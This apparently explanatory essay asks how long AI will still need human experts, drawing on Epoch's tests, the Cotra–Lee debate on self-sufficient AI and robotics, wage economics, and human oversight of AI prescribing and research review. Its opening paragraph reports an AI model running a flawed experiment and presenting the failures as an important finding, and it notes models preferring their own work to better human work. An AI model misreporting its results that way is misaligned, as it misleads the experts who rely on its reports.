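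An expert still had to notice the models' mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 made a chart that was too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. But Hong and colleagues had to remove a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

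In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that once again none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two of Anthropic's models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

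Epoch is one small organisation, and its tasks may be unusually hard to specify. Still, its results and the Remote Labor Index both indicate that late-2026 models can do a good deal of expert desk work but cannot yet replace most of the people who do it. People still contribute mainly by judging whether work is right and worth doing. The best result on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so this contribution may not be permanent.

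## Know-how and physical work that AI would still need people for

AI systems that do expert desk work still run on computers that people build, power and repair. Somebody has to replace a failed transformer, mine the copper for the new one and find out why a machine in a chip factory has started ruining chips. Some of this work requires dexterity that robots don't yet have, and some requires tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down. If human experts are still technically needed in an AI-run world, it will most likely be for this kind of work.

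### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defined self-sufficient AI in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. She means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To survive, such a population would need robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. It could grow for a while without new hardware by making its programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Later it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from its own industry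 and protect itself from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this work would eventually require science far beyond what humans know.

Self-sufficiency is a stricter condition than doing without human experts. AI systems that needed people only to carry boxes would fail Cotra's test, although none of those people would be experts. They could also fail because nobody had built enough robots, even if AI could operate robots well. Cotra intends this. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. Such quick automation seems more likely at an AI company than at a copper mine or an electricity supplier. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people still do a few tasks and it isn't clear how hard those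 people would be to replace.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20%. He and Cotra disagree mostly about physical work. As Cotra recalls an earlier exchange, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough bodies to work with.

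Lee's first reason is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, though hard for people, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult for them because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so robots have no data to learn touch from. Others reply that different sensors may be enough, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

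Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Some evidence supports her. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that robots would need a sense of force to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by training them on more demonstrations. This weakens the argument from touch, though both tasks are much simpler than repairing a jammed gearbox, which a mechanic has to do by feel.

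Lee puts more weight on repair and cost. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cotra believes the world already makes thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If factories built 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year, ten million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. But these totals include robots that have since broken. If each robot worked for a week and nobody could repair it, factories making ten million a year would have only about 190,000 working at any time.

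Cotra asked whether people could reasonably extrapolate such a trend once it had clearly begun, as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably but said that reliability does not improve as predictably. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%, a failure rate one hundred times lower.

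Lee's other example is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of engineering problems, maintenance and low profits. Low profits wouldn't hold back automation in chip factories in the same way, because demand for AI gives companies a much stronger reason to automate them.

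His last reason is that the work is scattered. People climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and cut down trees in remote forests. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile, so small sites may keep more people than the percentage suggests. At a mine with 500 workers, 1% of the work would keep five people busy. At a pumping station with two workers, it would take up a fiftieth of one person's time, but somebody would still have to live close enough to come. But one travelling repairer could look after many pumping stations, so distance raises the number of people needed without setting a minimum for each site.

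Lee therefore expects people and machines to keep working side by side. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid one, and it can do most of a job if a person brings it the parts. Companies may find it more profitable to automate 95 to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest than to pay for a robot that can do everything, so people may be employed to do work that machines could do.

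### Whether machines could maintain themselves

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued more broadly in 2023 that living things stay alive through abilities that evolved over billions of years, not through intelligence. Bacteria survive without understanding chemistry, and people digest breakfast without knowing how their cells do it. An AI model has none of these abilities and depends on "a body that humans maintain". If people cut the power and stopped the repairs, Fix says, it would last a few seconds at best. Fix sees no evidence that anything except evolution can produce a self-sustaining body, and thinks the best way to try would be to design an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years.

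Fix is right about today's data centres. Cotra also thinks AI would have to deal with decay continuously, but she expects robots to do the repairs, and Fix gives no strong reason why they couldn't. Power stations can't repair themselves, but they last for decades because workers have learned, rather than evolved, to inspect them and replace worn parts. A population of robots could last in the same way if it replaced parts faster than they failed.

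Fix argues more convincingly that people have many skills they hardly notice. One example is driving, which nobody takes as a sign of intelligence but machines still struggled with in 2023. Even Lee now says that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, and its engineers didn't need millions of years of evolution to produce it. This success is evidence against the claim that only evolution can produce such skills, though it doesn't show that engineers can reproduce all of them.

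Lee makes a more modest version of the same argument. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to make a steel finger that does. He thinks matching the human body might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Cotra replies that a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines based partly on biology. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence about how long this would take.

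### Robots at the end of 2026

Lee argued in a 2023 essay, which a reader quotes on Understanding AI, that few if any robots had the dexterity to repair power lines and underground cables or replace failing servers. Robots have improved since then, and much of the progress came in the last few months of 2026.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. In a proof-of-concept trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google did not publish the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line, according to a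 Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the rate applied to each bracket, a robot handling 1,000 brackets a day would leave 40 for somebody else to put right, and that person would not have to be an expert.

Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives the success rates for three of them:

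| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Fine finger work was still difficult for the previous version. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. Screwing in the bulb was probably harder than unscrewing it because the robot had to line up the thread first.

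General language models can now control robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It never failed at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

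Anthropic found that a model's success depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot. Models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. This fits Cotra's view that bodies are not the main obstacle, at least for simple tasks, though robot hands may still be a problem on harder ones.

Progress has also been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, acknowledges that robots are still slow and fail at most tasks on real hardware. It projects that if the recent pace continued for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest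 tasks on a leading test with real robots, for about $12 each. People could still be cheaper at that price, since someone who costs $35 an hour and does a task in five minutes costs about $3 per task.

These results make Lee's doubts about hands less convincing than they were in 2023. They have little bearing on his doubts about repair, because nobody in these tests kept a robot working for years or had one robot repair another.

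### A chip industry without its staff

Lee's main argument about knowledge is a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it could easily take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that textbooks don't contain, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

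The recent history of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC supports part of his case. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and it had already sent American engineers there for training. Money, machines and manuals were clearly not enough, but the know-how did transfer to Arizona. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said that the proportion of usable chips in early production there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. With experienced people to teach the newcomers, the transfer took a few years rather than decades.

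The industry also needs many kinds of skilled worker. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, projected that those companies would be short of about 67,000 workers by 2030, including roughly 27,000 engineers, 26,000 technicians and 13,000 computer scientists. The technicians do much of the hands-on work that Lee has in mind. The association was asking for public money for training, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate.

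One of Cotra's two answers to the thought experiment is that companies will already have trained AI on the know-how before anyone disappears, because automating a Taiwanese technician's job is profitable. Lee questioned how profitable it would be. He said a chip plant has already automated most of its routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries but might not make the plant run much faster. Collier and Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants, since TSMC cannot keep up with the demand for AI chips. Lee then suggested that the shortage might be of expertise that is hard to write down. If so, capturing it would be difficult but worth far more than a few thousand salaries.

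Training doesn't require anyone to write the know-how down. The robots that learned to use a key picked up the movements from recordings of a person steering them through the task hundreds of times. Chipmakers have also long transferred methods they could not fully explain. Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy was to reproduce a successful plant's equipment and procedures in every detail, because its engineers could not always tell which details mattered.

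Tacit knowledge can be as simple as knowing to hold a pot by its handles. In a simulated robot test described in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Most people would never think to write that instruction down, but once someone has, every copy of the model can use it.

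The other answer, which is less certain, is that AI could work the know-how out again. Faced with an unfamiliar machine, it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, and some mistakes show up only at the end, so each lesson can be slow and expensive. Learning by trial and error also requires a reliable memory. In the same robot test, a model with a record of its earlier actions put a block into a box in all four arrangements. Without the record, it succeeded in two and repeated the same failed movement in the others. However, thousands of copies could try different settings at once.

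Collier raised a harder problem for both answers. A chip plant depends on a long chain of suppliers, and there is less money in automating an obscure chemical works than in automating TSMC. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. If she is wrong, human experts could be needed longest in small trades that few people have heard of.

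Lee's thought experiment also makes the loss sudden, but AI would probably take over from experts who were still at work and could correct its mistakes. Even decades are a limited time. Tacit knowledge comes from doing the work, so if AI systems ran the next generation of chip machines, they would learn those machines' peculiarities. Human experts would stay ahead only in the parts of the job that people kept doing.

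### Hands or expertise

Cotra asked Lee about a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, imagines superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. A reader of Understanding AI points out that workers in Amazon's warehouses already take items off shelves and pack them largely as a machine directs.

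Such a society would still depend on people for physical work, but not for expertise. An AI that knew how to repair a transformer would still need somebody to carry out the repair. The need for human experts could therefore end well before AI became self-sufficient, even on Lee's slower forecast. Neither Cotra nor Lee disputes this point, which is the most important one in the debate for the argument from complexity.

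An AI speaking through an earpiece can tell a beginner which cable to cut, but it can't give them the steady hands of someone who has welded pipes for ten years. Building data centres already takes many skilled tradespeople. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that if demand is high, the United States will have to expand its apprenticeship programmes by at least 50% by 2030, and it also reports a shortage of instructors. How much of this training AI could replace depends on the trade. Suppose a four-year apprenticeship consists of three years learning regulations, diagrams and fault-finding, and one year practising with the tools. If an AI supplied the knowledge, a newcomer might be ready after a year. In a trade where most of the time goes on practice, AI would save much less, and the people who did the work would still be experts.

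Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going, and Lee did not object. She thinks a few thousand people might be enough in future if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the earpiece society would need tens of millions. For the more automated version, he was sure that thousands would be too few but could not say whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

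Cotra's and Lee's estimates may differ partly because they are counting different things. Cotra asks how many people it takes to sustain a population of AI systems, which need chips and electricity but no shoes or schools. Lee refers to "a modern civilization", with all its products and the materials that go into them. Neither has an actual count, and all these numbers are guesses until someone makes one. Cotra would like somebody to go through the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and record what people do at each stage.

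Growth increases the number of people needed if the machines' share of the work stays the same. Suppose ten million people are needed at first, and machines then take over 99% of the work, leaving 100,000 people. If output grows twentyfold and the machines' share stays at 99%, the number rises to two million. So Cotra's low figure and Lee's high one could both be right at different times, even with the same level of automation.

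Not all of these two million people would need to be experts. Professionals, craft workers and foremen made up roughly a third of American employment in 2000. If experts were the same share of the original ten million, there were about 3.3 million of them at the start. If the AI could direct nine in ten of the remaining workers through an earpiece, and the other tenth needed years of hands-on practice, there would be 200,000 experts after the twentyfold growth in output, or 94% fewer than at the start.

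A more complex society could need more people for this work. The scattered jobs Lee describes multiply when a society makes more kinds of things, because each new material may come from another mine or plant with its own awkward spaces. But the same society could redesign those places for its machines. Lee suggests that robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if the equipment had bigger knobs.

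## Reasons to keep human experts that do not depend on complexity

Suppose engineers do make the necessary changes, and machines eventually do every task at least as well as people. Human experts would no longer be technically needed, but employers or the public might still have reasons to keep some. Certain laws could even make the number of experts depend on how complex society is.

### Why hiring the worse worker can pay

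The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that comparative advantage could let people keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. He uses a textbook example in which an investor types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because typing would take time away from making deals.

Smith also compares a human doctor with an AI. The human provides care worth $200 in a one-hour appointment. With a given amount of computing power, the AI could provide care worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Smith doesn't say what an hour of the doctor's engineering would be worth, so suppose it is $100.

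| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $200 | $100 |
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |

If the AI does the medicine and the human does the engineering, they produce $1,100 between them, compared with $2,200 if they swap. The AI is five times as good as the human at medicine but twenty times as good at engineering, so its time is better spent on engineering. Each dollar's worth of care means giving up two dollars of engineering if the AI provides it, but only 50 cents if the human does.

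This argument works only if AI is scarce. Suppose an AI provides $1,000 of care an hour and a human doctor provides $200. If a clinic could rent as much AI as it liked for $50 an hour, $200 of care from an AI would cost $10, so the clinic would pay the doctor at most $10 an hour. But if engineering firms had bid the price of AI up to $2,000 an hour, the same care would cost $400 from an AI, and the clinic would be willing to pay the doctor almost $200 an hour.

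Smith's argument therefore works only if something limits AI but not humans. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many readers had missed this condition. He suggests two such limits: a shortage of computing power, and laws that restrict the land and energy available to data centres.

He doesn't think cheaper computing would remove the limit, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and bid its price up again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives some evidence for this in a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell. An H100, a common AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power. But Trammell points out that the value of a given amount of computation halved about every 18 months for most of the history of computing. The price of AI will stay high only if people find good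 new uses for it faster than factories make chips.

### Low wages, land and horses

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, agrees that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but denies that this protects their wages. Barnett uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is the number of workers, including AI systems that can replace people, K is the stock of buildings and machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × Y ÷ L.

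Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplies the number of workers by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. This could happen if AI spread much faster than other investment. Computing power has been doubling every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. If buildings and machines also multiply by 100, the wage falls by only 37%, because land is then the only thing in short supply. A 58% improvement in technology would offset that fall.

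Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, output per worker would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, a growing population of AI workers would push wages down.

In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because workers would die and the shortage would push wages back up. An AI that needs less energy than a person to do the same work removes this floor. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance within a century. These probabilities don't come from the formula, and wages that low wouldn't necessarily mean hunger, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

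Smith accepts part of this. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but keeping them took city land and a lot of people's time, which had both become more valuable for other purposes. The owners of AI could likewise bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on data centres. He also thinks chips may run short before energy does, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He could be right about the coming decades and Barnett about the distant future.

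Patel adds that it may be hard to fit people into production designed for AI, even where hiring them looks worthwhile in theory. The AI systems might work thousands of times faster than people and exchange messages that people can't read. Trammell agrees. Companies today sometimes refuse to automate even part of a job because a mistake there would spoil the whole product, and they might later refuse to employ people for the same reason. The table above leaves out this problem because it treats five appointments with the human as equal in value to one with the AI, even though a patient can't get a good diagnosis by combining five mediocre ones.

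### A job but not a profession

Even if Smith is right, his argument shows only that people would have paid work, not that they would work as experts. He says himself that they might cut hair or lay bricks instead of practicing medicine. People would have a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at relative to AI, which could be a job they can learn in a week.

Smith also draws a discouraging result from Korinek and Suh's model. While some tasks still require humans, specialists can charge a large premium for their skills. When machines take over the last of these tasks, the premium suddenly disappears. People still have work, but employers have little reason to pay more for a trained person than for an untrained one.

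Few people would then train as experts. If a working life lasts 45 years and training takes five of them, an expert has to earn 12.5% more than an untrained worker to make up for the lost earnings, not counting fees. If doctors and waiters both earned $10 an hour, doctors would not get that premium. Smith worries that medicine could pass to AI for a decade and then back to people, after the medical schools had withered away. Hiring human doctors would make financial sense again, but few would be available.

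### Paying for a human

For some goods and services, customers want a person and not just the result. Imas calls these the "relational sector" in *What will be scarce?*. His main example is the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated much of its work, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes made customers stay longer. Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks will still expand its use of AI wherever it helps staff to serve customers.

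Imas and a colleague also had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised bids by 44% for a print made by a human, but by only 21% for one made with AI. Imas takes this to mean that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists.

He expects the relational sector to grow because automation makes ordinary goods cheap, and people who can easily afford them spend more on other things. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. He cites a study in which rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for more than three-quarters of such shifts. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

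Trammell doubts that this comparison predicts the future. The rich have always spent more on performers, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, even though people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. He attributes this to inventors giving people other things to buy. Without foreseeing those inventions, somebody in Mongolia in 1400 might have predicted that people would one day have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers.

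Imas replies that he claims only that workers' share of income will remain substantial, not that it won't fall. Trammell has the better argument about shares, but a falling share can still pay for many jobs. If the economy grew a hundredfold while spending on human service fell from 30% of the total to 3%, that spending would grow tenfold.

It is less clear how much of this work would require expertise. Imas includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Teachers, nurses and therapists train for years, but most waiters and tour guides do not. When people object that not everyone can be an artist, he answers, "You don't need to be Picasso." In his view, customers just need to feel that somebody made the product for them.

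In the interview with Patel, Imas imagines a doctor whose work has all been automated by AI except telling patients the diagnosis and supporting them. This remaining work takes tact, but the AI could supply the medical knowledge. Patients might still prefer someone who understood the diagnosis and could answer their questions without looking at a screen. Imas says that nobody has the data to tell which jobs are relational, and proposes asking people how much more they would pay for a human to do a particular task. To show whether people want an expert, the survey would also have to offer them the option of an untrained human.

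Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, expects relational jobs to depend on whom people know, because AI would give everyone the same knowledge. One of her examples is a 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city who sat on the boards of hospitals and orchestras. Many liked the work because it gave them responsibility they were not qualified to have in a paid profession. Rich volunteers are an unusual group, but the example shows that an institution can value people for their connections and care little about their training.

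In Imas's argument, demand for human service depends on income, so a rich society with a simple economy might employ more human teachers than a poorer one with a complex economy.

### Doctors who check an AI

People may also want human experts to check what AI does. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

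Suppose each check takes five minutes. Checking the first 500 patients would take a physician about 42 hours, and checking a sample of 20 each week after that would take an hour and 40 minutes. If the sample stayed at 20, the weekly checking time would be the same whether the AI had a thousand patients or a million.

A fixed sample is less careless than it sounds. If p is the AI's error rate and n is the number of decisions checked, the margin of error in estimating p is about

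2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With an error rate of 5% and 400 checks, the margin of error is about two percentage points, however many patients there are. Rare errors are much harder to catch. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, 400 checks have only a 4% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the error is, not on how complex society is.

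New kinds of decision are different, because success with acne is weak evidence of an AI's skill with heart disease. Utah already had a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. That pilot has its own checks, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more pilots that started alongside the acne one, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy. If every new function needs its own checks by someone who understands it, the checking work does grow with complexity.

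People may also want somebody to answer for mistakes, but that person need not be an expert. The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and running the service and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Elsewhere the law is less clear. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but the health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company behind an AI takes on the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. An insurer can compensate a patient even if no doctor was involved, so liability keeps human experts in work only if the law requires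 a licensed person's signature.

Some decisions are political, such as how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each cancer that a screening programme finds. Voters may insist that humans make these decisions even if AI understands the medicine better. Trammell thinks that rules reserving lawmaking, judging and jury service for humans are only transitional, because societies with more efficient AI-run politics would outcompete the rest. That is a guess about the distant future, and many countries have kept juries for centuries even though a judge alone would be quicker.

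But jurors are not experts, and legislatures don't have to grow as they deal with more subjects. The US House of Representatives has had 435 members almost continuously since 1913, while the economy has become far more complex. Legislators would want expert advice, but some or all of it could come from AI systems.

### Judging work that nobody could have done

Acne treatment is an easy case for oversight because the physician could have written the prescription without the AI. Oversight is harder when an AI does something its human checkers could not do.

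STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but its list of submissions has 1,665. If every paper needed three reviews and the 99 committee members wrote them all, each member would write about 50 instead of 24. In practice outside reviewers share the work, but the amount of checking has still doubled in a year because papers have become easier to produce, rather than because society has become more complex.

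STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five papers and requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for their work. Reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for their decisions. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video of one of them explaining the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof, not that the proof is correct. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language without any human having to follow it. STOC asks for more than a correct proof because researchers also attend to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer questions is little use to them. The conference therefore wants human experts even where checking the proof doesn't require them.

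Computers can't check a research plan in this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, while another researcher would choose it in an estimated 77%. Most models did about as well as guessing.

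Human experts therefore seem to have something to add, although the test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The 77% figure also overstates the researchers' reliability. Before the discussions, and with uncertain judgements included, they agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. One expert may be a poor check on AI, and a panel that discusses its judgements takes more people.

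*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals that six AI models wrote using only research available in 2025 with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals nearly as well presented but much less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared. Because the experts were predicting success rather than observing it, those ideas may have been bad, or the experts may have underrated them for being unfamiliar.

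These researchers learned to judge research by doing it. If AI did all of it, the next generation would have to practise on problems nobody needed them to solve, just as the experts in the proposed strategic reserve would practise on simulators. A physician who checked 20 acne prescriptions a week and never treated a patient would probably lose some skill too. Oversight can keep human experts employed for a long time, but only if somebody pays for the practice they need to do it well.

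### Laws that would tie experts to complexity

How much complexity affects the number of human experts depends on what the law requires. The earlier estimate based on Stross's figures gave 7,400 kinds of specialist work with 500 experts in each, or 3.7 million experts. Suppose AI could do all of this work, and that both the number of kinds and the total amount of work then doubled. The table shows how many human experts would remain under each of four laws. The starting point is a rough guess, and all the other numbers are invented.

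| Law | Human experts at first | After complexity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every decision, in a third of the time it would take to do the work | 1.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Every function has five humans who can check it | 37,000 | 74,000 |
| A national inspectorate of 5,000 checks samples of everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI may do no more than the work of 3.3 million experts | 400,000 | 4.1 million |

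The limit on AI has by far the largest effect, because people have to do all the work above it. Smith favours a similar limit on data centres, though to protect land and energy rather than professions. The limit on AI would be hard to keep because the country would need ten times as many human experts. If it could not train them, it would have to raise the limit or stay simpler. Employers might also use their limited AI for the most skilled work and hire people for the rest.

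A law requiring every function to have its own human experts creates a weaker link, which people could loosen by letting the same team check similar functions. Requiring human approval of every decision would keep far more experts but lose much of the saving from using AI. In Utah's acne pilot, that requirement ends after 100 patients.
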